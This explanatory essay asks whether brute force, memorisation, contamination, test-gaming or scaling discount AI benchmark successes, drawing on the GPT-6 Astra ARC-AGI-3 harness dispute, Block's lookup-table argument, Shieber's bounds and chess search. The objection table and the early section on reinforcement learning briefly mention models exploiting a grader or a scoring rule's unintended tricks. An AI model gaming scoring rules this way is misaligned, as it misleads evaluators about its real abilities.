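# Is Brute-Force Search or Scaling Real Intelligence? The Objections Used to Discount AI Systems, and How Each Can Be Tested

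## How an objection discounts an AI system's success

When a computer program succeeds at a task that people thought needed intelligence, critics often accept the success but deny that it is evidence of intelligence. They say that the program tried every possibility, that it had the answers in its training data, or that its makers just made it bigger. Critics raised such objections to chess programs in the 1990s and now raise them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

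A dispute from September 2026 is typical. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about the time of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. AGI is roughly a machine that can learn and reason as broadly as a human. Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the score to the harness, the software around the model, because the same model scored 62.7% with a plainer version of that software.

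The argument has a form that turns up again and again. Take a system S, a feat X and a process P:

1. S did X.
2. S did X by process P.
3. P is not intelligence.
4. So S's doing X does not show that S is intelligent.

An argument of this form is a disqualifier argument. Premise 2 is a factual claim about the system, which critics sometimes assert without checking. Premise 3 is a philosophical claim. The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because it removes a piece of evidence without replacing it. A student who copied her exam answers may still know the subject well, and discarding her exam doesn't show whether she does.

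Five values of P account for most of the arguments about AI.

| Objection | Process that the critic alleges | How a critic might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-forced | The system tried very many candidates with little guidance about which were promising | "It just kept guessing until something worked." |
| Memorised | The system recalled a stored training example instead of working the answer out | "It has that proof by heart." |
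| Contaminated | The training data held the test items, or close copies of them | "Those questions had been on the web for years." |
| Gamed | The system exploited the scoring method, or a cue that gives the answer away | "It worked out what the grader checks for." |
| Merely scaled | The developer added parameters, data or computation and kept the method much the same | "That's last year's model with a bigger electricity bill." |

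The labels overlap because contamination, which concerns the data, often leads to memorisation, which concerns how the model produced its answer. AI developers sometimes raise these objections too. *The Automated Understudy*, from Notes from the Circus, recounts that in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test it had curated, partly because the leading models could reproduce some of the human-written solutions.

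### Language models, benchmarks and harnesses

Most of these objections concern a particular stage in developing or testing a language model, so the stages need a short description.

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. The calculation depends on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Much of this text comes from the web, so it can include exam questions and their answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates the attempts,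 and training makes the kind of output that scored well more likely. A model trained this way learns whatever the rule rewards, including tricks its developer did not intend.

A model can answer at once or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reviews work in which just prompting models to write these steps substantially improved their performance. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, is trained further to use long chains of thought, typically with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. It may fail a problem when the tester limits it to a short chain but solve the same problem when allowed a long one.

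A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable. A model's score can also depend on the harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, remembers and may use during a test. The research organisation Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

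ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes the two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, both features that OpenAI designed for its own models. Neither harness supplies solutions to the puzzles. The adapter adds continuity with the model's own earlier work, and few people would discount a human player's score because she remembered her last move. Constantin's objection holds against anyone who compares 99.9% with a rival's score on the Standard harness, but it doesn't show that the model contributed little. Even 62.7% is far above the scores under 1% that the best models got when the test came out, as reported in Semafor's *AI research foundation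 releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

### Two readings of the same objection

"P is not intelligence" can mean two things. On the conceptual reading, P could never be intelligence, however well it performed. On the evidential reading, P's success is weak evidence of ability, because P would fail on other cases.

When a critic says a program "just brute-forced" a hard puzzle, the critic may mean that going through candidates one by one isn't thinking, even if a machine could solve every puzzle in the world that way. Or the critic may mean that this puzzle happened to have few enough candidates for blind trial to work, and that the program will get nowhere on a puzzle with more. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes the second kind of objection when it treats the chess computer Deep Blue as narrow AI because its ability does not carry over to unrelated problems.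 Giving the program a larger puzzle, or one of another kind, would test this second objection.

Asking a critic what they would say if the system also passed the new cases usually shows which reading they hold. A critic who holds the evidential reading would have to withdraw the objection or at least look for a new one, while one who holds the conceptual reading could keep it.

The conceptual reading has support in some serious definitions of intelligence, which refer to how a system acquires its skills. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for. Anyone who accepts this definition can discount a skill that took a huge number of training examples to learn, even if the skill is flawless. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares Chollet's definition with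 those based on performance and finds that performance definitions may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, while Chollet's may be so tight that its benchmark only measures skill at one class of puzzle.

Other versions of the conceptual reading are weaker. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that any substantive difference from the human strategy shows that a model's solution lacks generality. Their counterexample is a network that has learned a general method of addition unlike the one people use. It is competent at addition because it can correctly add any numbers it is given, whereas a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent. The example works well against people who infer a lack of generality from strangeness, but does little against critics who think the word "intelligence" doesn't apply however general the method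 is. Davies, in *Happy Deep Blue Day*, compares that dispute to asking whether boats swim, where the answer depends on the language (no in English, yes in Russian) and we learn nothing about boats from it.

Critics often assert both readings at once. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the plausible evidential claim that high scores on well-known and often gameable tasks are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. They also make the conceptual claim that their opponents conflate ever more sophisticated statistical approximation with intelligence itself. Better tests could overturn the evidential claim, but it is hard to see what test result could count against the conceptual one, and the paper's evidence of unreliable performance does not support it.

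### Why a pass may show very little

A score often can't settle the evidential reading, because a system could get the answer right with or without the ability being tested. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commonsense benchmark: Sammy wanted to go to where the people were, so where might he go? The options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". A system that understands the question will choose "populated areas", but so will one that merely associates "people" with "populated". That association is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Melanie Mitchell made the same complaint in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) about benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension", on which the machines of the day outscored humans without having the general ability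 the name describes.

A little probability makes the point exact. Suppose that a system has either the real ability or only a shortcut, and that it passes a test item. The pass changes the odds by a factor known as the likelihood ratio:

odds of ability after the pass = odds before × (probability of a pass given ability ÷ probability of a pass given the shortcut)

If a system with the ability passes an item with probability 0.9, and a system with only the shortcut passes with probability 0.8, a pass favours ability by 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 to 1. An observer who began at even odds moves from 50% to about 53%. Fresh items are ones that were never published or were written after the developer collected the training data. If a system with only the shortcut passes these with probability 0.1, a pass favours ability by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 to 1, and the same observer moves from 50% to 90%. It would take nineteen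 passes on old items to match one pass on a fresh item, even if each old item counted as independent evidence.

The numbers are invented, but the lesson doesn't depend on them. The important quantity is how much worse the shortcut would do, which a high score doesn't show. Testers have to measure it separately, for example by writing new items or altering old ones so that the cue no longer predicts the right answer.

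The conclusion also depends on prior opinion. A sceptic who starts at 9 to 1 against ability moves to 8 to 1 against if the system passes an old item, and to even odds if it passes a fresh one. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about the same good result, though results on more fresh items should bring their views closer.

Failures need similar care. Under the same assumptions, a failure on a fresh item counts 9 to 1 against ability. That ratio holds only if an able system rarely fails for other reasons, and Millière and Rathkopf point out that it might fail because of confusing instructions, too little room for a chain of thought, or interference between two mechanisms inside the model. Psychologists allow for this with human subjects, such as a student who knows the material but panics. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models are quick to say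 that a success may not reflect competence, but much slower to say that a failure may not reflect a lack of it.

The choice between ability and shortcut is also a simplification, because a system can have both. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which a small network had already formed a general method for an arithmetic task while its memorised answers still interfered with its performance.

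### The AI effect and moving goalposts

Defenders of AI have long complained that once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. This is called the AI effect. *The AI effect today* (2025) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking." Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* made famous a shorter version, credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson traces how the standard moved from chess to Go, and then to the International Mathematical Olympiad.

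Davies suggests that the revisions happen because people have a mystical view of intelligence, so a method they fully understand no longer looks intelligent to them. If so, the revisions reflect a bias that would also disqualify human thought once somebody explained it.

But there is a more respectable reason to revise a test than dislike of machines, and chess is the standard example. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that humans do draw on general abilities to play chess, and that researchers had assumed a machine would need the same abilities to play it well. Machines then won without them, and what their builders had learned carried over only to similar board games. Researchers had supposed that a program without general ability had almost no chance of beating a champion. Correcting that estimate lowers the likelihood ratio, which makes the win weaker evidence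 of general ability.

A reasonable revision is easier to tell from an evasion if the critic said beforehand what would count. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, December 2024) did this through a bet. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed ten tasks, including following the plot of an unseen film, writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; if not, Brundage gives $20,000. They agreed that eight would be strong evidence of generality and that a collection of ten separate systems would not qualify, so neither can dispute that point later. Marcus's response to Astra was consistent with these terms. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) called it impressive, denied that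 its ARC score proved AGI, and added that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks.

Success in the bet would be hard to explain away. Four of the ten tasks are at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do, and a system must manage at least two of those four to reach eight. Failure would be weaker evidence, because a machine could fall short and still be more capable than nearly everyone alive.

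ARC Prize's record is also good, though slightly less clear. The foundation says it warned at launch that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI. It also reports that one of its own predictions failed. It had expected AI to need many more moves than people do, but Astra, with the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels. However, according to Semafor's account of the launch, the foundation promised a test that would warn when true AGI arrives. Readers who remember that promise but missed the caveat will naturally feel that the foundation has changed its standard.

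A critic who raises an objection only after a system succeeds may still be right, since nobody in the 1960s could have listed every way a program might win at chess without general ability. But a critic who revises the standard afterwards should be able to describe the process the system used and name a case where it would fail. Otherwise, by saying "it doesn't count", the critic is only expressing a reaction.

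Enthusiasts can also change the standard, by lowering it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse those who announce AGI of having redefined it, from flexible competence across many environments to high scores on standard benchmarks or the ability to do a large share of paid work. Enthusiasts, too, can be asked which definition they were using before the scores came in.

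## Whether the way an answer is produced matters: the lookup table argument

The conceptual reading of a disqualifier argument assumes that how a machine produces its answers matters in its own right. Many computer scientists reject that assumption. They hold that intelligence is what a system can do, so a critic who concedes that the machine performs well has nothing left to object to. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, often using the example of an imaginary machine that holds a perfect conversation by looking up each reply in a stored list.

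### Intelligence as performance alone

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns the performance view into an exact mathematical formula. The formula is based on a single definition, condensed from those of psychologists and AI researchers: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

In their framework, an agent chooses actions, and an environment returns observations and rewards, which are numbers indicating how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. The goal is part of the environment, so a tester can change the goal by setting up a different environment.

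An agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and that pay out at most 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
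- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30. They justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

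The weighting is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter admit that K depends somewhat on the choice of programming language, and that another choice could change which of two agents ranks higher. No one can compute K exactly, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) looks for a workable substitute.

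The formula gives narrow systems low scores. Deep Blue's score is very low because chess is only one of the environments that count, and a fairly complex one. A crude program that only records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. But the formula contains no term for how an agent arrives at its actions.

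Under this definition, the most intelligent possible agent is one called AIXI, which gets the highest possible score by unlimited brute force. Before each move, AIXI considers every program that could be generating its environment, gives simpler programs more weight, and drops those that conflict with what it has seen. It then works through every possible future under each remaining program and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The preference for simple programs is a kind of guidance, but it doesn't lead AIXI to skip any program or future. No computer could run AIXI, because K is uncomputable, and the calculation would be far too large even if it weren't.

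Brute force does lower the score when the agent carries out its trial and error in the environment. Legg and Hutter remark that an agent could eventually solve a problem by trying a vast number of solutions, and that this might not take much intelligence. A robot that tries ten thousand keys in a lock will lose reward wherever quick success earns more. If it instead checks the same ten thousand keys in its head and then inserts the right one, it loses nothing, because the measure ignores how much computation the agent uses.

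They deliberately left out how much computation an agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They do count how fast an agent learns from experience, which is closer to the efficiency that Chollet's definition is about.

A lookup table could therefore come very near the top of the scale. Suppose a table lists AIXI's next action for every possible history up to some enormous length. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so if the table is long enough, the reward remaining after it runs out is negligible on average, and its score can be made as close to AIXI's as desired. Nobody could compile such a table, but under the definition it would rank above every human being. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result. They call the possibility of a table that passes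 for intelligent "worrisome", but reply that they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, so long as it can solve a huge range of problems.

### Block's machine

Ned Block (1981) argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that such a table would have no intelligence at all. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than other people. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

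Before arguing against the conversational definition of intelligence, Block put it in about the strongest form it can take. The original version relied on a judge, and judges are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, impressed his secretary so much that she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore removed the judge and defined intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody ever makes.

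His argument against it runs as follows.

1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so there is a finite number of conversations that fit into an hour of typing.
2. In some of these conversations one party's lines are all sensible. That set is finite too, and a very large team with enough time and money could in principle write it out. To keep the replies consistent, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
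3. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second line, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth line of one of them. It goes on like this until the hour is up.
4. The machine therefore has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, and the repaired definition counts it as intelligent.
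5. But all it does is match strings. It has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity for sensible conversation is not sufficient for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces the idea to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who saw that a machine with a complete dictionary of responses would satisfy Turing's definition without doing what people normally call thinking. Block developed the idea and answered several objections. The machine differs from a two-way radio, which also emits intelligent replies, because the person at the other end of a radio has to hear each question before answering it. Block's programmers never hear the judge and may all be dead by the time of the test, so the capacity to answer belongs to the machine. The argument also applies beyond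 typed conversation. If a robot's eyes and ears deliver digital signals, it can sense only a finite number of things in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each.

### Jones and the Martians

A defender of the performance view can accept the argument up to the toaster comparison and then ask why a machine that can discuss anything should count as stupid. The defender can also ask whether the critic is just adding a condition of their own to the word "intelligent".

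Block answers with the example of a chess player called Jones, who plays two of the world's best grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and plays brilliantly against both. He does this by copying each grandmaster's moves into the other game, a trick he read about in a comic book. Once people learn this, they stop taking his games as a sign of intelligence, without changing what they mean by the word. Block concludes that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances, and that performances mislead to the extent that they merely echo somebody else's intelligence. The lookup machine echoes its programmers in this way, because any clever pun it makes was thought of by one of them.

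Jones illustrates the evidential reading well but gives less support to the conceptual one. The two grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones either wins one game and loses the other or draws both. With only one grandmaster, he would have no moves to copy. He cannot play brilliant chess and only appears to in this arrangement. A better test would expose him, whereas nothing the judge could type within the hour would expose the lookup machine. Someone can therefore dismiss Jones and still hold that a machine that really could answer everything would be intelligent.

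In a footnote, Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, without programmers. He seems to have seen that echoing was not quite the point. He explains that the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is of the most elementary kind. His argument depends on this reason, which is different from the one Jones illustrates.

The argument also invites the charge of chauvinism, which Millière and Rathkopf make against people who discount a method because it isn't human. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles from ours. Block agrees that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent. But his argument rules out only one way of producing sensible behaviour, and doesn't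 require everything intelligent to work like a human being. For the same reason, he doesn't think that every programmed machine merely displays its programmers' intelligence. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, much as children do even though they owe so much to their parents.

Block says the table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps to do with applying abstract principles, and wishes he could say more about what that richness is. His argument doesn't require him to, just as one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition.

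That is fair, but it limits how later critics can use Block's argument. AIXI stores no answers that anyone else worked out and would compute each move itself, through an enormous calculation, so the argument doesn't apply to it or to any other system that searches. People do compare language models with Block's machine. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), for example, says that GPT-4 can seem like a thought experiment come to life. But critics who want to apply his conclusion to a language model would have to show that the model works like the table, since his argument gives no general account of which processes are rich enough to count as intelligent.

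The lookup table argument has more force against Legg and Hutter. They reply that they want machines that work, which is a good reason for engineers to adopt their measure. But they also say that their equation captures the concept of machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense", and anyone who finds it absurd that a long enough lookup table could outrank every human has a reason to doubt that. Legg and Hutter can accept this result, and I know of no argument that would force them to reject it.

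### How large the table would have to be

The obvious objection to the machine is that nobody could build it, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. If a judge had only ten possible remarks at each turn, the programmers would need 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies for three turns and more than 10^20 for twenty.

Block estimates how many hour-long conversations are possible in English. He starts with the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes (arbitrarily, he says) that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences to the hour. That gives 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block argues that this doesn't matter because the performance view is a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every logically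 possible case, including machines no one could build.

Block suggests that if matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head. The team could also shrink the table by restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or by storing a branching tree with a single reply to each input, which avoids repeating the same openings. They could aim lower too, since real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. A modest table combined with some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as they do. Block admits that these reductions only postpone the combinatorial explosion, since "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence".

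Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, worked out how long they could postpone it. The calculation in Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, starts from the rate at which speech carries information. English carries about one bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess from those before them. At five characters a word and 200 words a minute, that comes to 1,000 bits a minute, or about 16.7 bits a second. An hour carries 60,000 bits, so there are about 2^60,000 different conversations of that length, which is a number of some 18,000 digits. (Block's total is much smaller mainly because his hour holds 2,000 words and Shieber's 12,000.)

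For the store, Shieber assumes one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres across, which he calls a gross overestimate. He gives the universe a radius of 6.9 billion light years, half the distance that light could have travelled since the Big Bang. Such a store would hold about 5 × 10^183 bits, or roughly 2^610. If each conversation takes up just one bit, the longest conversation that the table can cover is

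t = 610 bits ÷ 16.7 bits per second ≈ 37 seconds.

Even that limit is too high, because a signal from the far side of this store would take billions of years to arrive. A machine that has to answer within the conversation can't keep any part of its table further away than light can travel in that time. Shieber therefore shrinks the store to a radius of about 37 light-seconds, which lowers the limit to 27.2 seconds. He then shrinks the store again to match, which lowers the limit to 27.1 seconds.

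The limit hardly moves when the assumptions change, as these results of his show.

| Size of the store | Storage density | Longest conversation covered |
|---|---|---|
| The universe, ignoring signal travel time | One bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe ten times older, ignoring signal travel time | One bit per Planck volume | 37.2 seconds |
| The largest store that can answer in time | One bit per Planck volume | 27.1 seconds |
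| The largest store that can answer in time | Limited by surface area, as in quantum gravity | 18.1 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the Earth | One bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| A sphere with a radius of one mile | One bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| A sphere with a radius of one mile | A terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

This is because every extra second of talk multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A universe with ten times the radius would have a thousand times the volume, but that would only make room for conversations 0.6 of a second longer. Leaving out half of all conversations would halve the table, which would make room for only another 0.06 of a second.

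A tree needs branches only for what the judge says, so if the machine does half the talking, the limit rises from 37 seconds to about 73. Typing is slower than speaking, which extends the time further but not the number of words. Even with both adjustments, the time stays far below an hour. In his earlier paper, Shieber allowed for an error of a thousand orders of magnitude in the capacity of the universe, and it could still hold a table for only about 800 words. He also answered the suggestion about infinitely divisible matter. According to work in quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely matter divides.

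### What a conversation can show

A judge can ask only a few of the possible questions, so Shieber also has to infer the machine's general capacity from the replies the judge sees. He compares this to throwing darts at a board without looking. If 75 of 100 random darts land on red, it is very unlikely that less than half of the board is red. Similarly, if a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it gets through more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that keeps passing therefore almost certainly has the general capacity, and if the conversations are longer than half a minute or so, it can't have that capacity by storing all the replies.

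This depends on the judge being unpredictable. If the programmers can guess what the judge will ask, a small table is enough, and Shieber warns that a transcript of a rigged demonstration looks as good to an outsider as a transcript of a real one. A small table is also enough for any test with a fixed list of questions, since the answers to a thousand published questions fit easily on a phone. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a lookup table when the test is a published benchmark, where the question becomes how much the system has stored.

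*There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* concludes that the memorising-machine objection is invalid. I think that is too strong, and that Shieber's 2007 paper puts it better. It grants Block's point that such a machine is conceivable, so passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. It then argues that passing can still be overwhelming evidence of intelligence, given some very weak assumptions about physics. Block was attacking a definition meant to hold in any universe, so the size of ours doesn't answer his objection. But people who talk to an actual machine in our universe can rule out the table after a minute or two of unpredictable conversation.

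*Understanding AI* (2024) accepts that a humanlike lookup machine is at best a logical possibility, but argues that the objection still shows behavioural methods can never fully overcome the problem of systems that talk sensibly and understand nothing. This is true if "fully" means with logical certainty, but the same is true of nearly everything else people learn by observation. A reason to doubt that a particular machine understands has to rest on a possibility that could actually occur.

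Shieber says that he has blocked one argument against the Turing test and that others might succeed. Ruling out the table also doesn't show what a successful machine does instead. Still, a machine with room for 2^610 bits could face any of 2^60,000 conversations, so to get through the hour it would have to handle about 2^59,390 conversations for every bit it stored. It would need rules that apply to remarks nobody had listed. ELIZA had such rules too, but they treated very different remarks alike, which showed that it was a program. A machine that passed would need rules that group remarks by the reply they deserve. This is at least part of what people mean when they say that someone follows a conversation.

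### Other ways to exclude the table

In 2005 the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but argued that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviourism, the view Block meant to refute.

The objection works only if something is wrong with how the machine talks, even though every reply is sensible by stipulation. One possible fault is that its words aren't connected to its surroundings. The machine may say that it is raining because a programmer wrote that line years ago, and it would say the same in a drought. Someone who watched it for a week, instead of just reading the transcripts, could notice. Answering a similar complaint, Block says that a machine can be ignorant of current events and still imitate an intelligent person, such as a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news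 for twenty-five years. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Crusoe knows whether it is raining on his island. The robot version's table, however, takes in everything its senses deliver, so the robot mentions rain when rain falls on it, and no difference in behaviour remains. Ben-Yami's objection is therefore strong against the typing machine but much weaker against the robot.

Others have tried to keep the performance view by adding a condition that excludes the table. Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He also thinks the condition fails. If a machine must avoid explosive methods altogether, humans may not qualify, because our own methods may also explode, but too late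 to matter. If a machine only has to postpone the explosion, some version of the table may qualify. Shieber's figures largely remove this second worry for machines in our universe, but such a table remains logically possible.

Block had another example, in which size doesn't matter in the same way. A computer holds a description of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move, and so what you would type. The calculation doesn't become unmanageably large as the conversation gets longer, because the computer just solves the same equations again. Block thought this computer would imitate your philosophising without doing any itself, though he admitted he hadn't properly argued for this. By 2002 he had told Shieber that the passage about such simulations went too far. I think he was right. Few people are as confident that a complete simulation of a person lacks intelligence as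 they are that a list does, which suggests that the intuition about the list rests on how little the machine does with each question.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) tries to put a number on that. For a table with m entries of b bits each, its measure is log₂ m ÷ (m × b), roughly the range of cases the table covers per bit of storage. A table of 1,024 entries of 10 bits scores about 0.001, and doubling the number of entries nearly halves the score. A table for every conversation of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, scores about 10^−400. This agrees with Block's verdict and reverses Legg and Hutter's, since bigger and more capable tables rank lower. But Legg and Hutter's rat is a problem for this measure. If two systems can do exactly the same things and one needs twice the storage, a measure of this kind rates that one as less intelligent, though many people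 would just call it wasteful. Compactness looks more like evidence that a system has found general rules than like intelligence itself.

None of these conditions would satisfy John Searle, who published the Chinese room argument in 1980. People often confuse it with Block's argument. Searle imagined himself in a locked room, following English instructions for handling Chinese characters so well that his written answers pass for those of a native speaker, although he understands no Chinese. *Representation in large language models* describes the man in the room as using a lookup table, and Legg and Hutter also treat the two arguments as nearly the same. But the instructions could be any program, however compact or ingenious, and Searle concludes that no program produces understanding merely by manipulating symbols. Block rejects that conclusion and holds that some symbol-manipulating systems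 are intelligent, though his table isn't. Searle's argument therefore lets a critic discount any program without examining it, but a critic who follows Block has to find out how the machine works first.

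## Exhaustive search in chess and mathematical proof

Chess programs are a good place to start studying how machines work, because for decades their builders chose the method themselves, and it was search. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, many people said it had won by brute force. Whether they were right depends on how much guidance the program had about which moves to examine.

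### How a program searches a game

A chess program lists every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply, which produces a branching tree of possible games. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (van Gelder, 1997) puts the typical number of legal moves at about 35. The tree quickly grows too large to follow to checkmate, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there with a formula called an evaluation function. The simplest kind adds up the program's pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a knight as 3 and a queen as 9, and subtracts the opponent's total.

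The program then works backwards from these scores using a rule called minimax. Suppose high scores are good for White. The program gives each position where White is to move the highest score among the positions one move later, and each position where Black is to move the lowest. Once it has worked back to the current position, every available move has a score, and it plays the best one for its side.

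Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. Suppose the program has fully examined White's first move and scored it 0, meaning the game stays level. It then turns to a second move, and the first reply it checks wins a knight for Black, a score of −3. Black can always choose that reply, so White can't do better than −3 with this move, and the program can drop the move without checking Black's other 34 replies. If it had started with a reply that loses Black's queen, it couldn't have ruled the move out and would have had to keep checking, so the saving depends on checking the strongest moves first.

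The difference is enormous. For a search eight moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, the number of positions at the bottom of the tree is:

- without pruning, 35^8, or about 2.3 trillion;
- with ideal pruning, 35^4 + 35^4 − 1, or about 3 million.

The second figure is the number of positions the program must examine to prove a score correct. To show that White can get at least this score, the program needs only one good move at each of White's turns but must consider all 35 replies at each of Black's four turns, which makes 35^4 positions. Showing that Black can hold White to this score takes another 35^4, with the roles reversed. One line of play belongs to both sets, so the total is 2 × 35^4 − 1.

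At 200 million positions a second, the first search takes more than three hours and the second takes 0.015 seconds. No program prunes ideally, because it would already have to know the best moves, but a program can get closer by first trying moves that are likely to be good, such as captures. Brute force is therefore a matter of degree, since two programs can search to the same depth and choose the same move even though one does 750,000 times as much work.

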